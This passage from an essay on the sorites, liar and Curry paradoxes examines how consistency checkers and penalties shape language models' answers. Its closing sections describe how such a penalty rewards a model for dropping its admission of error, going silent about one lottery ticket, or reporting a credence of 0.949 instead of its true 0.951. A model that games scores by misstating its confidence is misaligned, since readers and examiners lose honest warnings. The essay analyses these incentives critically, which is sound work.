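Philosophers have proposed many ways out, and they disagree about whether the person who says no has made a mistake.

| View | The separate steps | The general claim | Are the ordinary speaker's beliefs inconsistent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epistemicism (Williamson) | One is false, and nobody can find out which | False | Yes |
| Supervaluationism (Fine, Keefe) | Some are not true, but none is false | False | Yes |
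| Degrees (Edgington) | Each is close to clear truth | As far from clear truth as possible | Yes |
| Strict-tolerant logic | Acceptable singly but not in a chain | True by a relaxed standard | Only by the strict standard |
| No heaps (Unger) | True | True | Yes, because she believes in heaps |
| Inconsistent language (Eklund, Horgan) | Speakers are drawn to accept them all | Speakers are drawn to accept it | Yes, and her grasp of the word explains why |

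Timothy Williamson and other epistemicists think that "heap" has a sharp boundary that we cannot discover. Perhaps 113 grains make a heap and 112 do not. Williamson explains our ignorance by a margin for error, meaning that we can know a pile is a heap only if slightly smaller piles are heaps too. A correct verdict right next to the boundary would therefore be luck. Epistemicism fits the credence analysis well, because the credences are then about where a real boundary lies.

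The usual objection is that words get their meaning from how we use them, and nobody uses "heap" as if the 113th grain mattered. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on vagueness, Charles Sanders Peirce made a similar point in 1902, when he traced the uncertainty to unsettled habits of language rather than to ignorance. Williamson replies that use does fix meaning, so the boundary could not move unless people used the word differently, but that no theorist of any school can calculate a word's meaning from the facts about its use. That is a fair reply, though it leaves us unable to find either the boundary or the rule that fixes it.

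Delia Graff Fara's version of epistemicism also explains why each step looks true. She thinks the boundary moves with the speaker's interests. A gardener comparing two cherry trees of nearly the same height has little to gain from calling one tall and the other not, so she treats them alike. The boundary therefore never falls between the two trees she is comparing.

Kit Fine's supervaluationism, from 1975, locates the uncertainty in language. "Heap" can be made precise in many acceptable ways, and a statement is true if it is true on all of them and false if it is false on all of them. Each way puts the boundary somewhere, so the general claim that one grain never makes the difference is false. But different ways put it in different places, so no particular step is false.

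The objection is that supervaluationists must accept "some number of grains is the smallest that makes a heap" while denying that this is true of any particular number. They answer that the sentence only sounds like a claim about a sharp boundary. "Heap" would have a sharp boundary only if some particular number were truly the smallest, and none is. Keefe, who defends this view, thinks people believe that no number is the smallest because they confuse this with similar claims that are true. She also thinks such oddities are worth accepting in a theory that does better overall. She advises us to reason only from premises that are true on every way of making the word precise. This rules out "no number is the smallest" but allows "adding a grain to a heap leaves a heap".

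Edgington's theory is the closest to the treatment of the preface. She gives each statement a *verity* from 0 to 1, which measures how close it is to clear truth. A verity is not a credence, since someone who has counted the grains may still give "this is a heap" a verity of 0.5. But verities combine like probabilities. Suppose Tim and Tek are both borderline cases of "tall" and Tim is slightly taller. "Tek is tall and Tim is not" has a verity of 0, although each half may be near 0.5, because anyone who counts Tek as tall must also count Tim as tall. Each step from one pile to the next has a verity close to 1, but the small shortfalls add up over hundreds of steps until the conclusion is plainly false.

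Keefe objects that the general claim has a verity of 0. The theory was attractive because it seemed to explain why the premises of the heap argument are so convincing, namely that they are nearly true. But the general claim is as convincing as any of the steps and is nowhere near true. Edgington replies that the long argument is the basic one, and that we must understand the general claim through its instances. This seems to explain people's belief in the general claim backwards, for the reason Keefe gives about steps that nobody has ever considered.

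Two other disputes concern the theory's foundations. Decock and Douven (2017) try to explain why verities should behave like probabilities, by deriving them from the way our concepts relate to one another. *Verities and truth-values* rejects Edgington's suggestion that verities and ordinary truth and falsity are two compatible descriptions of the same thing.

Other degree theorists treat a general claim as only as true as its least true instance. "One grain never matters" is then nearly true, and they can again say that this is why it convinces us. But two premises that are true or nearly true now lead to a false conclusion. Some of these theorists respond by redefining validity so that a valid argument's conclusion is never less true than its least true premise. This makes modus ponens invalid. On the most common version of degree theory, if A is true to degree 0.5 and B to degree 0.2, then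 "if A then B" is true to degree 0.7, so the conclusion, B, is less true than either premise.

Pablo Cobreros, Paul Égré, David Ripley and Robert van Rooij keep the general claim but limit how far we can reason from it. Their strict-tolerant logic, published in 2012, has two standards of assertion. A borderline pile is both a heap and not a heap by the tolerant standard, and neither by the strict one. An argument is valid if strictly true premises guarantee a conclusion that is at least tolerantly true. If we take a grain from a pile that is strictly a heap, what remains is at least tolerantly a heap, so the step is valid. But the next step needs a strictly true premise, and we may no longer have one.

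This logic fits surprisingly well with what people say. In experiments by Sam Alxatib and Jeff Pelletier, many participants agreed that a man of middling height was both tall and not tall. The drawback is that in this logic we can't always prove something and then build on it, as we normally expect to. Defenders of the logic reply that where there are no borderline cases, as in arithmetic, the two standards coincide and we can chain arguments as usual.

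Peter Unger concluded in 1979 that there are no heaps. He accepts that one grain is not a heap and that adding or removing one grain never changes whether something is a heap. His critics point out that if 1,000 grains are a heap, the second claim implies that even one grain is. Unger avoids the contradiction by denying that 1,000 grains are a heap. But by the same reasoning, "bald", "rich" and "poor" apply to nobody, and most of what people say with such words is false. A defender can reply that false sentences are often useful, as talk of the sun rising is, though this makes it harder to explain what is so wrong with saying that one grain makes a heap.

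Matti Eklund and Terry Horgan think the fault is in the language. Eklund holds that understanding a vague word involves being inclined to accept that tiny differences don't matter, even though that claim and the obvious facts about the two ends of the series can't all be true. Horgan holds that the standards governing vague words can't all be satisfied at once. (Some philosophers take a similar view of the word "true".) On either account, an ordinary speaker is inconsistent because she understands the word, so her inconsistency is very different from that of the model whose verdict depended on the word "no".

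A speaker can avoid explosion by refusing to reason from a claim, even if she feels drawn to it. Horgan thinks sensible speakers do this. They say no single pile is both a heap and not a heap, and if someone tries to lead them down the series one grain at a time, they eventually stop answering.

New solutions continue to appear. *An observer-based approach to the sorites paradox* (Tzouvaras, 2026) suggests that the change happens when the observer isn't watching. This explanation suits a man who goes bald over twenty years, but it is harder to apply to a row of piles that someone can see all at once.

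### Being made to name a boundary

A builder who wants a checker to mark the short version as inconsistent has to choose a logic first. *Vagueness and the Connectives* (Holliday, 2024) treats "young" the same way. Someone one second old is young, someone three billion seconds old (about 95 years) is not, and there is no exact second at which a person stops being young. Together these claims are inconsistent in both classical logic and intuitionistic logic, which does not assume that every statement is either true or false. A more recent theory by Fine makes them consistent by dropping the law of excluded middle, the rule that every statement or its negation holds.

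In orthologic, first developed for quantum mechanics, they are consistent for another reason. Orthologic keeps excluded middle but drops distributivity, the rule that lets us infer "either A and B, or A and C" from "A, and either B or C". Holliday motivates this with an example about rain. From "it might be raining, and either it is raining or it isn't", distributivity would let us infer "either it might be raining and it is, or it might be raining and it isn't". The second half sounds contradictory, so we would have to conclude that it is raining merely because it might be.

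Most builders will still use classical logic. Suppose an examiner asks a model about every pile from 1,000 grains down to 1 and allows only "heap" or "not a heap" as answers. Philosophers call this a *forced march*. A model that begins with "heap" and ends with "not a heap" has to switch somewhere, perhaps between 113 grains and 112. If the model then denies that one grain can make the difference, it contradicts its own verdicts. It can avoid the penalty by claiming that one grain can make the difference and that 113 is the boundary, though it has no evidence for that number.

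A penalty on credences pushes the model the same way, as it did with the free will claims. If a model is certain of both ends and gives every step a credence of 998/999, the product of the credences is about 0.37, so the loss of Calanzone and colleagues is −ln(1 − 0.37), or about 0.46. The loss reaches zero only if the model gives up one of the ends entirely or becomes certain that some particular step fails, so training would reward it for picking an exact cutoff.

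Allowing "unclear" as a third answer makes the series of questions easier to answer, but the model must now switch twice, from "heap" to "unclear" and from "unclear" to "not a heap", and neither switch has an obvious place. Borderline cases have borderline cases of their own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on vagueness gives the example of twilight, which separates day from night but has no clear beginning. The entry also warns that declaring a question unclear can stop people looking for an answer that exists. For example, one can find where a snake's tail begins by following the ribs, even though the question may seem to have no answer. A model that learned to call everything borderline would be consistent but not very useful.

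Diana Raffman's work suggests a more forgiving reading of the march, because she thinks vague words have many permissible stopping places. Going down a list of ballerinas' ages from 60 to 20, one competent speaker might stop saying "old" at 33, another at 32 and another at 31 and a half, and none of them would be wrong. A stopping place differs from a boundary, because a boundary would make everyone who stopped elsewhere mistaken. On this view, a model that stops at 113 grains in one conversation and at 97 in another has made no mistake. An examiner comparing the two conversations would still count its answers about every pile in between as contradictory.

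Raffman has also suggested that speakers who switch become disposed to reclassify some of the items they have just passed. Someone who first says "not a heap" at 112 grains might then say the same of 115, which she called a heap a moment earlier. An examiner who goes back up the series should therefore expect the model to switch back at a different number.

But on almost every theory of vagueness, a model is mistaken if it calls 60 grains a heap and then, without changing how it uses the word, denies that 97 grains are a heap. We can catch this by checking whether the model ever accepts a smaller number and rejects a larger one, without requiring it to name a boundary.

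### Models that settle borderline cases

A model could fall into false precision even without a consistency penalty. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) describes a model settling on one reading of a term that has several legitimate ones. The paper includes vague terms as well as ambiguous ones. "Harmful" is ambiguous because harm may be physical, emotional or reputational, and it stays vague even when someone specifies emotional harm. A careful definition can remove the ambiguity but will still leave borderline cases.

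To comply with a law against library books that depict "sex acts", an Iowa school district in 2023 screened its catalogue with ChatGPT instead of reviewing every book by hand. Gur-Arieh and colleagues point out that the Bible is a borderline case because some passages allude to sex acts. A bare yes or no hides what a librarian most needs to know, which is that one could argue it either way. They attribute such answers partly to users, who often want one label, and partly to training that rewards confident answers and penalises hedging.

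Gur-Arieh and colleagues offer a taxonomy of nine risks with examples, not an experiment, and call their contribution "conceptual and diagnostic". The closest they come to data is a result from He and colleagues, who had a panel of models apply the written principles Anthropic uses in training. The models disagreed about what counts as a benefit to humanity in 85 per cent of scenarios. This shows that different models settle the same vague term differently, but not that any of them settles it too quickly. Gur-Arieh and colleagues say they would be at least as worried if the models had agreed, so neither agreement nor disagreement could count against their account. A better test would compare how confident a model is about borderline cases with how divided careful people are about them.

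Their most useful example is a content moderation system, described by Dave Wilner, in which a model judges each post against several paraphrases of the same policy. If the verdicts differ, the system flags the post as borderline and sends it to the people who write the policy, because the wording may need work. Training the model to give the same verdict on every paraphrase would remove this signal without making the post any less borderline. Huang's trials showed that models also change their verdicts for reasons unrelated to the case, so the signal is imperfect. A designer could estimate how often such changes happen by running the paraphrases on posts that are clearly allowed or clearly forbidden.

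### When does a person begin?

The number of grains in a heap matters to almost nobody, but an argument of the same form comes up in the ethics of abortion. It takes about 266 days for a fertilised egg to develop into a newborn baby:

- A newborn baby is a person.
- A single day of development never turns something that isn't a person into a person.
- A newly fertilised egg is not a person.

Opponents of abortion sometimes argue that a baby is a person, that one day of development cannot make the difference between a person and a non-person, and that the fertilised egg is therefore a person too. Someone who starts from the claim that the egg is not a person can use the same premise to argue equally well that the baby is not a person. The premise therefore doesn't favour either conclusion.

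People dispute both ends of this series, unlike those of the heap. Many opponents of abortion believe on independent grounds that the egg is a person. The philosophers Michael Tooley and Peter Singer deny that newborn babies are persons in the sense that carries a right to life. Someone with a credence of 0.95 that the baby is a person and 0.7 that the egg is not can therefore give the claim about single days a credence of up to 0.35, the sum of her doubts about the two ends (0.05 and 0.3). An examiner who treats both ends as certain, as with the heap, would be taking sides on abortion.

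A thinker can also have a good reason to name a boundary. Someone who believes that a soul enters the body at a particular moment, or that consciousness switches on abruptly, will reject the claim about single days and say roughly when the change occurs. Lawmakers name boundaries for practical reasons. The law in Great Britain permits most abortions only up to 24 weeks of pregnancy, and a supporter of that limit need not think that anything momentous happens on the last day. Keefe allows for stipulations of this sort, where people agree to treat a borderline case as settled for a particular purpose. But if a model gives day 150 as the start of personhood only to keep its answers consistent, it has neither discovered a boundary nor relied on one that people have agreed to use.

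The word "person" is ambiguous as well as vague. It can mean a living human organism, a being with conscious experience or a being with a right to life, and each meaning has borderline cases at a different stage of development. An examiner has to know which meaning a model is using in each verdict before counting two verdicts as a contradiction. A model can say without contradicting itself that a twelve-week fetus is a person in the first sense but not in the second.

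## Handling self-reference: the liar

The liar sentence, "This sentence is not true", leads to a contradiction in a few short steps, using only rules that most people follow every day. The contradiction does not depend on vague words or on anyone being unsure of anything. Avoiding it requires giving up one of those rules, and philosophers disagree about which.

### The contradiction, line by line

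Let L be the sentence "L is not true". Besides logic, the argument needs one principle about truth, namely that a sentence is true if and only if things are as it describes them. For example, "snow is white" is true if and only if snow is white. The principle lets us go from a sentence to the claim that it is true, and back again. This derivation follows one in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Liar Paradox* (2011):

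| Line | Statement | What justifies it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | L is true or L is not true. | Excluded middle |
| 2 | Suppose that L is true. | Supposition |
| 3 | Then L is not true. | Truth principle (L is the sentence "L is not true") |
| 4 | So L is true and L is not true. | Conjunction of lines 2 and 3 |
| 5 | Suppose instead that L is not true. | Supposition |
| 6 | Then L is true. | Truth principle (the sentence "L is not true" is L) |
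| 7 | So L is true and L is not true. | Conjunction of lines 5 and 6 |
| 8 | L is true and L is not true. | Reasoning by cases, since both halves of line 1 lead here |
| 9 | The moon is made of cheese. | Explosion |

The conjunction rule, which is usually blamed for the preface paradox, does not cause the liar paradox. Without it we could still derive "L is true" and "L is not true" as separate conclusions, and small doubts do not accumulate over the derivation.

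Many people's first reaction is to call the sentence neither true nor false, which works for "This sentence is false" but not for L. A sentence that is neither true nor false is not true, so line 5 applies to L and line 6 follows.

Giving up excluded middle isn't enough either. Lines 2 and 3 show that if L is true, it is not true. The rule of *reductio* lets us reject any supposition that leads to its own denial, so L is not true. The truth principle then implies that L is also true.

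### The barber and the blackboard

Suppose a man in a village shaves all the villagers who do not shave themselves, and nobody else. If he shaves himself, he is one of the people he doesn't shave. If he doesn't, he is one of the people he does shave. The contradiction has the same form as the liar's, yet it worries nobody, because it only shows that no such man exists. We had no reason to believe in him apart from the story. (A barber from the next village could do the job without any difficulty.)

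The liar sentence plainly exists, because anyone can write it down, even by accident. In an example from Charles Parsons, someone writes on a blackboard "The only sentence on the blackboard in room 101 is not true", without realising that she is in room 101. A ban on such sentences would have to depend on facts such as which room she is in. Formal languages that can describe their own grammar also produce such sentences.

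A ban on self-reference might not be enough anyway. Stephen Yablo's version of the liar paradox has an infinite queue in which everyone says "Nobody behind me is telling the truth". Suppose the first person is telling the truth. Then nobody behind the second person is telling the truth, so the second person's statement is true, which makes the first person's false. So somebody behind the first person must be telling the truth, but the same argument applies to whoever that is. Nobody in the queue talks about their own statement, although philosophers still argue about whether the example is circular.

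### Why small doubts do not help

In the preface and lottery paradoxes, a thinker could coherently give every belief a credence near 1 because the doubts were spread over many beliefs. The liar needs only one instance of the truth principle:

L is true if and only if L is not true.

This statement is false in classical logic whatever the world is like, so a coherent thinker gives it a credence of 0. It gets the lowest possible score on Kevin Knight's measure of inconsistency.

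A credence of 0.5 that L is true does not solve the problem. It makes "L is true" and "L is not true" equally likely, but the instance holds only if both statements are true or both are false, which has probability zero in classical probability.

If the woman at the blackboard is 90 per cent sure that she is in room 102, she can be 90 per cent sure that the truth principle holds for her sentence, because in room 102 it would be an ordinary sentence about another room. Once she sees "101" on the door, her credence that the principle holds has to fall to 0, even though she has learned nothing new about truth.

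The contradiction can also be spread over several statements. The Stanford entry gives a dialogue in which Max says "Agnes's claim is true" and Agnes says "Max's claim is not true". Deriving the contradiction takes two instances of the truth principle, so the doubts about the two must add up to at least 1. If a hundred speakers form a loop, in which each says the next speaker's claim is true except the last, who says the first speaker's claim is not true, the derivation takes a hundred instances. A credence of 0.99 in each would then be coherent, as in the preface paradox. But we believe each instance only because we believe the general principle, as with the steps of the heap argument, and L alone reduces the credence in that principle to 0.

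Someone who keeps the truth principle for L therefore can't defend herself by saying that everyone makes mistakes. She has to argue that classical logic is wrong about L, or that her inconsistency comes with understanding the word "true".

### Restricting the truth principle

A natural response for a classical logician is to accept every instance of the truth principle except those that lead to paradox, as Paul Horwich proposed in 1990. But in the case of Max and Agnes, we can avoid the contradiction by dropping the instance for either Max's claim or Agnes's, and nothing favours either choice. Vann McGee replied in 1992 that Horwich's proposal cannot be carried out. He proved that there are infinitely many ways to keep as many instances as possible, and that no computer program could list the instances kept by any of them.

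Tarski's solution, from the 1930s, separates languages into levels. The lowest language has no word for truth. The next has "true₁", which applies only to sentences of the lowest language, the one after that has "true₂", and so on. A sentence can never state its own untruth because no language has a word for truth that applies to its own sentences.

The drawback is that "true" in English doesn't seem to come in levels. If it did, "It is true that it is true that 2 + 2 = 4" would contain two different words spelled "true". Saul Kripke pointed out that the remarks in an ordinary conversation often can't be assigned levels. If Ann says that everything Ben says is true, and Ben says the same about Ann, each remark would have to be on a higher level than the other. A defender of levels also has to explain why we can't define "true at some level", which would bring the paradox back.

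Tyler Burge and other contextualists keep the levels but hold that context determines which one applies, much as it determines who counts as "everyone" in "everyone is here". This fits the way people reason about the liar. We conclude that L is defective and therefore not true, then notice that this is what L states, so it seems to be true after all. According to Burge, the second "true" has a wider meaning than the first, so there is no contradiction. The objection is that we have little reason to think "true" changes its meaning like this, except that this would solve the paradox.

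### Sentences with no truth value

Kripke's 1975 theory assigns truth values in stages. We start with sentences that don't mention truth, such as "snow is white". At the next stage we add "'snow is white' is true", then "it is true that 'snow is white' is true", and continue until nothing new appears. The liar never receives a value, because we would need to have already decided whether it is true in order to decide whether it is true. It is neither true nor false, and excluded middle fails for it.

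A supporter of this theory cannot state what it implies about the liar. She wants to assert that L is not true because it falls into the gap. But "L is not true" is L, so her assertion falls into the gap too. The theory also has no logical truths. Even "if L, then L" has no truth value, because it amounts to "either L is not the case or it is".

A variant keeps classical logic by counting every sentence in the gap as not true. Its supporters can assert that L is not true, but they must add that this assertion isn't true either.

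Hartry Field's 2008 theory adds a better "if" to Kripke's. This "if" obeys modus ponens and makes "if A, then A" hold for every statement, so the truth principle holds for every sentence, including L. But the logic is weaker, because Field gives up excluded middle for sentences like L and also gives up conditional proof, the rule that lets us suppose A, derive B and conclude "if A, then B". He can describe L as not *determinately* true, but "This sentence is not determinately true" is a new liar. Field handles that one with a stronger notion of determinacy, which leads to another liar, and so on for infinitely many notions. Philosophers use the word *revenge* for this pattern, in which the concepts used to solve one paradox can be used to state another.

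### Both true and false

Graham Priest accepts the argument up to line 8 and concludes that L is both true and not true. He thinks truth is the aim of assertion and that this supports both the truth principle and excluded middle, so he gives up explosion instead, which makes his system, the Logic of Paradox (LP), a *paraconsistent logic*. Beall, Glanzberg and colleagues (2026), in *Notes to Liar Paradox*, credit the logic to F. G. Asenjo, who published it in 1966, and its name to Priest.

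In LP a statement can be true, false or both:

| P | Q | not P | P and Q | P or Q | if P then Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | false | true | true | true |
| true | both | false | both | true | both |
| true | false | false | false | true | false |
| both | true | both | both | true | true |
| both | both | both | both | both | both |
| both | false | both | false | both | both |
| false | true | true | false | true | true |
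| false | both | true | false | both | true |
| false | false | true | false | false | true |

(Here "if P then Q" means "not P, or Q", as in propositional logic.) An argument is valid if its conclusion is at least partly true, meaning true or both true and false, whenever all its premises are. Explosion fails on the row where P is both true and false and Q is only false, because P and "not P" are then at least partly true but Q is not. So if P is the liar, we can accept both P and "not P" without having to conclude that the moon is made of cheese.

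The old argument for explosion goes from "P" to "P or Q", and then from "P or Q" and "not P" to "Q". In LP, the first inference is valid but the second is not. We use the second whenever we solve a problem by elimination. If my keys are either in the car or on the table, and they aren't in the car, I look on the table. Priest can say that this reasoning is safe as long as none of the statements involved is both true and false. Critics reply that he has trouble stating that condition. In LP, the truth of "not P" doesn't rule out the truth of "P", so "this statement is not both true and false" might itself be both.

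### Curry's paradox

A paradox that the logician Haskell Curry published in 1942 tests whether Priest has found the real source of the problem. It involves no negation at all. Let K be the sentence "If K is true, then all numbers are prime". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Curry’s Paradox* (2017) gives the argument in six steps:

1. Suppose that K is true.
2. Then, by the truth principle, if K is true, all numbers are prime.
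3. So, by modus ponens, all numbers are prime.
4. We supposed that K is true and derived that all numbers are prime. By conditional proof, if K is true, all numbers are prime.
5. Line 4 is K itself, so by the truth principle K is true.
6. By modus ponens from lines 4 and 5, all numbers are prime.

We have "proved" that 4 is prime. Giving up explosion would not have blocked the argument, because it never uses a contradiction. The philosopher Peter Geach observed in 1955 that nobody can solve this paradox just by adopting "a queer sort of negation".

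With the "if" in the table, LP can treat K as both true and false without implying that every number is prime, because modus ponens fails on the same row as explosion. But a logic without modus ponens is hard to use, so Priest also has a stronger "if" that obeys it. A Curry sentence built with the stronger "if" can't be both true and false, because modus ponens would then imply that every number is prime. Priest therefore has to block the argument at another step.

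Arthur Prior noticed in 1955 that the two kinds of paradox have the same structure:

| | Negation paradoxes, such as the liar | Curry |
|---|---|---|
| Rule that produces the absurdity | From A and "not A", infer anything (explosion) | From A and "if A, then all numbers are prime", infer that all numbers are prime (modus ponens) |
| Rule that gets us there | If A implies "not A", conclude "not A" (reductio) | If A implies "if A, then all numbers are prime", conclude that conditional (contraction) |

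Priest rejects explosion for the liar and contraction for Curry, which is awkward because he also argues that paradoxes of the same kind should have the same kind of solution. The Stanford entry on Curry's paradox suggests it may be enough to show that some rule fails in each case, even if it is a different rule. In work from 2015, Jc Beall treats the two paradoxes more uniformly by giving up modus ponens as well as explosion. Many logics with truth-value gaps have similar difficulties, and some that can handle the liar fail on a Curry sentence.

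Curry's paradox also has a version about valid arguments. *Two Flavors of Curry's Paradox* (Beall and Murzi 2013) argues that solving the ordinary paradox doesn't automatically solve this one, which may force us to rethink what validity is. Field's *Disarming a Paradox of Validity* replies that we don't need to do anything so radical.

A sentence closely related to Curry's can appear in a preface. Suppose the preface to the book of 300 claims includes the sentence "At least one statement in this book, *including this one*, is not true". If that statement were untrue, the book would contain an untrue statement, which would make it true. So it must be true. Then some statement in the book is untrue, and since it can't be this one, it must be one of the 300. The author has proved that she made a mistake without checking any documents, and the same proof would work for a book of 300 correct sums.

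Makinson's preface avoids this problem because it covers only the other statements in the book. An examiner should likewise ask a model whether all its *other* answers are correct.

### Truth as a faulty concept

On the last kind of view, our concept of truth is inconsistent. Matti Eklund, whose account of vague words is similar, thinks that anyone who understands "true" is disposed to accept the truth principle for every sentence, even though the instances can't all hold. The word still has a meaning, which is whatever comes closest to making the principle correct. This explains why lines 3 and 6 seem hard to resist. But explaining why people accept a principle gives no reason to think it is right, so Eklund's account may excuse the speaker without supporting her belief.

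Kevin Scharp would instead replace truth, for careful work, with concepts that don't generate paradoxes. He compares truth with the concept of mass before Einstein, which served well enough until physicists needed more precision. One of his replacements keeps only the half of the truth principle that takes us from a sentence to the claim that it is true, and another keeps only the half that takes us back, so no single concept supports both line 3 and line 6. The drawback is that we would have to give up the ordinary word "true" whenever precision mattered, including in philosophy, where we use it constantly.

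### What a contradiction checker takes for granted

The builder of a consistency penalty can't stay neutral among these views. Suppose an examiner asks a model two questions, "Is L true?" and "Is L not true?", and passes the answers to a checker that uses classical logic:

| Position | "Is L true?" | "Is L not true?" | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tarski | Rejects the question | Rejects the question | Nothing to check |
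| Burge | Yes, in the wider sense | Yes, in the original sense | Contradiction, unless the checker separates the senses |
| Kripke's gaps, or Field | Declines to say yes | Declines to say yes | Contradiction, if "no" is the only other answer |
| Classical variant of Kripke | No | Yes | Passes |
| Priest | Yes | Yes | Contradiction |

A model that passes the check has adopted a disputed theory, and the penalty would train other models to adopt it too. If the builder also adds the truth principle to the checker as a fixed rule, all four combinations of yes and no answers contradict that rule, so the model receives the same penalty whatever it answers.

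Changing the checker's logic to LP doesn't make the checker neutral either. LP allows every basic statement to be both true and false, and in that case so is everything we can build from them with "not", "and", "or" and "if". An LP checker would therefore never report an inconsistency, even if a model accepted all three free will claims or said that Paris both is and isn't in France. Priest doesn't believe contradictions are common, and he has proposed a version of LP that treats as few statements as possible as both true and false. But a builder who uses that version still accepts his view of the liar.

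The choice of logic matters much less for most philosophical questions. Someone who thinks the liar sentence is both true and false has no special reason to think that people both do and don't act freely. Classical logic causes problems mainly when a model makes claims about truth itself.

### Models that see paradoxes too often

A builder might instead ask a language model to decide what counts as a contradiction. Bae (2026), in *Phantom Paradoxes*, found that some models treat circular talk about truth as inconsistent even when it isn't. One of his examples has three statements:

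- A: B is true.
- B: C is false.
- C: A is false and B is true.

Each statement depends on another, so we can't start with one whose truth we already know. But if we try all eight combinations of truth values, exactly one is consistent, with A and B true and C false.

Bae built 56 circular problems like this, with four to six statements each and exactly one solution. He gave them to four open models released in 2024 and 2025, along with a matched version of each. In the matched version he replaced the references that closed the loop with TRUE or FALSE, according to the solution, which removed the circularity but kept the right answer the same. The models had to say whether a given statement was true, false, undetermined or part of an inconsistent set, and "inconsistent" was always wrong.

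On average, the models gave that answer 31.0 percentage points more often for the circular problems. The gap was 57 points for Gemma 2 and 44 for the larger of the two Llama models. It was only about 12 for Qwen3-VL and the smaller Llama, and the smaller Llama's gap could have been due to chance. The models answered 32 per cent of the circular problems correctly, compared with 72 per cent of the matched ones.

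To check whether the models made these mistakes just because the circular problems are harder, Bae rewrote each problem as a list of conditions on bits, with no mention of truth. The models did even worse on these, with 18 per cent correct, but they called them inconsistent 36.4 percentage points *less* often than the circular versions. Their most common mistake was to answer that the solution was undetermined. They correctly identified problems with no solution 64 per cent of the time in the circular wording but only 16 per cent in the rewritten one. The models seem to have been reacting to circular talk about truth more than searching for a contradiction, which would have raised their scores on a test that contained only real paradoxes.

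Bae also looked for signs of the answer inside the models, using simple sums to find a pattern of activity that separates true statements from false ones. Just after a model read a question, this pattern gave some signal of the right answer for the non-circular problems but none for the circular ones. The rewritten problems also showed almost no signal. So a missing signal alone did not make the models say "inconsistent", but a missing signal together with circular talk about truth often did.

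One set of test sentences resembles the barber story. "Both are the case: this very sentence is true; this very sentence is false" describes something impossible, so it is false, and calling it false leads to no contradiction. Qwen handled every plain liar sentence correctly but labelled all eight sentences of this kind inconsistent. It treated sentences that state a contradiction as if they led to one whether we call them true or false.

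Individual answers in the study were not very stable. When Bae reran 256 of the problems one at a time, 81 labels changed, although the gap between circular and matched problems stayed about the same. The models are also modest by current standards, and a model that tried every combination would not make this mistake.

Lee (2026), in *When Language Describes the Impossible*, found a similar habit in Gemma 3 4B, a small model from Google. The model had to label 85 statements as coherent, contradictory, paradoxical or underdetermined. The statements were built from 17 cases, including the liar, the barber, a square circle and the ship of Theseus. The model labelled 31 of the 32 paradoxes correctly, but it used that label 58 times in all, including on half of the 24 plain contradictions and 8 of the 17 coherent statements. Its overall accuracy was 55.3 per cent.

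Lee then checked whether the model's internal activity distinguished coherent statements from the rest. A simple classifier trained on that activity reached 79 per cent on a measure where guessing scores 50, while classifiers that saw only a statement's words or length scored at most 54. The model may therefore have had information about coherence that it didn't use in its answers. But every coherent statement in the test was a control written to contrast with a puzzling one, so the classifier may have picked up some other difference between the two groups. Lee acknowledges this and adds that the accuracy figure depends on the categories chosen.

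Whether the barber case is a paradox depends on whether the barber is one of the villagers. Lee's version is "A barber shaves all and only villagers who do not shave themselves", with "paradox" as the correct label. A model that answered "coherent" and explained that the barber lives in the next village would have been marked wrong.

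## Working out which answers a penalty rewards

A checker only detects that some answers conflict. A model can remove the conflict in several ways, and training pushes it towards whichever way loses the least reward. If someone can score the individual answers for truth, they can work out in advance which way that is with simple arithmetic.

Dr. Truthlove's threshold of 0.95 came from a rule that gives 1 point for a true statement, deducts 19 for a false one, and gives nothing for withholding. Suppose a model is scored by this rule, and a checker then deducts a fixed number of points if its answers cannot all be true together.

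### Dropping the admission of error

Suppose a model has written the book of 300 claims. As with Dr. Truthlove, the expected score is 0.80 points for each claim and about 0.02 for the admission of error.

| What the model asserts | Expected score without a penalty | Expected score with a penalty of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| All 300 claims and the admission | 240.02 | 239.92 |
| All 300 claims | 240.00 | 240.00 |
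| 299 claims and the admission | 239.22 | 239.22 |

With any penalty above 0.02, the model does best to drop its admission that it may be wrong and keep every claim. It won't assert that the book is free of error, because its credence in that is only 0.049 and the assertion would lose about 18 points on average. The book still contains about three mistakes, but its readers no longer get a warning.

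The model doesn't need to do this calculation, because training does the equivalent by rewarding some answers more than others. The admission earns 1 point in about 95 books out of a hundred and loses 19 in the other five. The average gain is so small compared with this variation that a trainer would have to score roughly 50,000 books before the gain exceeded one standard error. But the penalty applies to every book that includes the admission.

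The result depends on the length of the book. With fewer than 299 claims, the credence that at least one of them is false is below 0.95, so the model has no reason to assert the admission. With more than 458, the admission is more probable than any single claim, and the model loses the fewest points by dropping a claim to restore consistency. In a book of 500 claims, dropping a claim loses 0.80 points and dropping the admission loses 0.87. The admission and the 499 remaining claims then together imply that the dropped claim is false, although the model is 99 per cent sure that it is true.

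### Going quiet about one lottery ticket

The same thing happens in the lottery. With a thousand tickets and one winner, each statement of the form "this ticket loses" is worth 0.999 − 0.019 = 0.98 points on average, and "some ticket will win" is worth 1. If the penalty is above 0.98, a model scores higher on average by withholding judgment about one ticket. It can be any ticket, since the statements about them are all worth the same.

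Suppose the model gives no answer about ticket 417. Its beliefs are now consistent, but together they imply that ticket 417 will win, which has a probability of one in a thousand. Anyone reading all its answers might suspect that the model had inside information. If an examiner asks about ticket 417, the model has to say "I don't know", because "it will lose" would make its beliefs inconsistent again and incur the penalty.

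The 25 theories of consciousness are a less artificial example. If the model has a credence of 0.04 in each, calling a theory false is worth 0.96 − 0.04 × 19 = 0.20 points. A penalty above 0.20 would lead the model to call 24 theories false and say nothing about the last, and a reader could easily take that silence for an endorsement. If one theory were slightly more probable than the others, the model would say nothing about that one, since denying it is worth the least. That is better than choosing at random, but the theory might still have only a 4.5 per cent chance of being true.

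### Stating 0.949 instead of 0.951

An examiner who asks for credences can use a *proper scoring rule*, a score that is best in expectation when the model states its true credence. Squared error is one example. If the model's credence is p and it states q, its expected error is

p × (1 − p) + (p − q)²

The first part is the same whatever the model states, so misstating a credence costs (p − q)².

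Now suppose the examiner also deducts points for contradictions between statements whose stated credence is above 0.95. The model's honest credence that its book contains an error is 0.951. If it states 0.949 instead, the admission no longer counts and the contradiction disappears, while its expected accuracy score falls by only 0.002², or 0.000004. If the penalty for the contradiction is larger than that, the false report has the higher expected total, so the combined score is no longer proper.

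| Case | What costs least to give up | Cost of withholding it | Cost of stating 0.949 for it |
|---|---|---|---|
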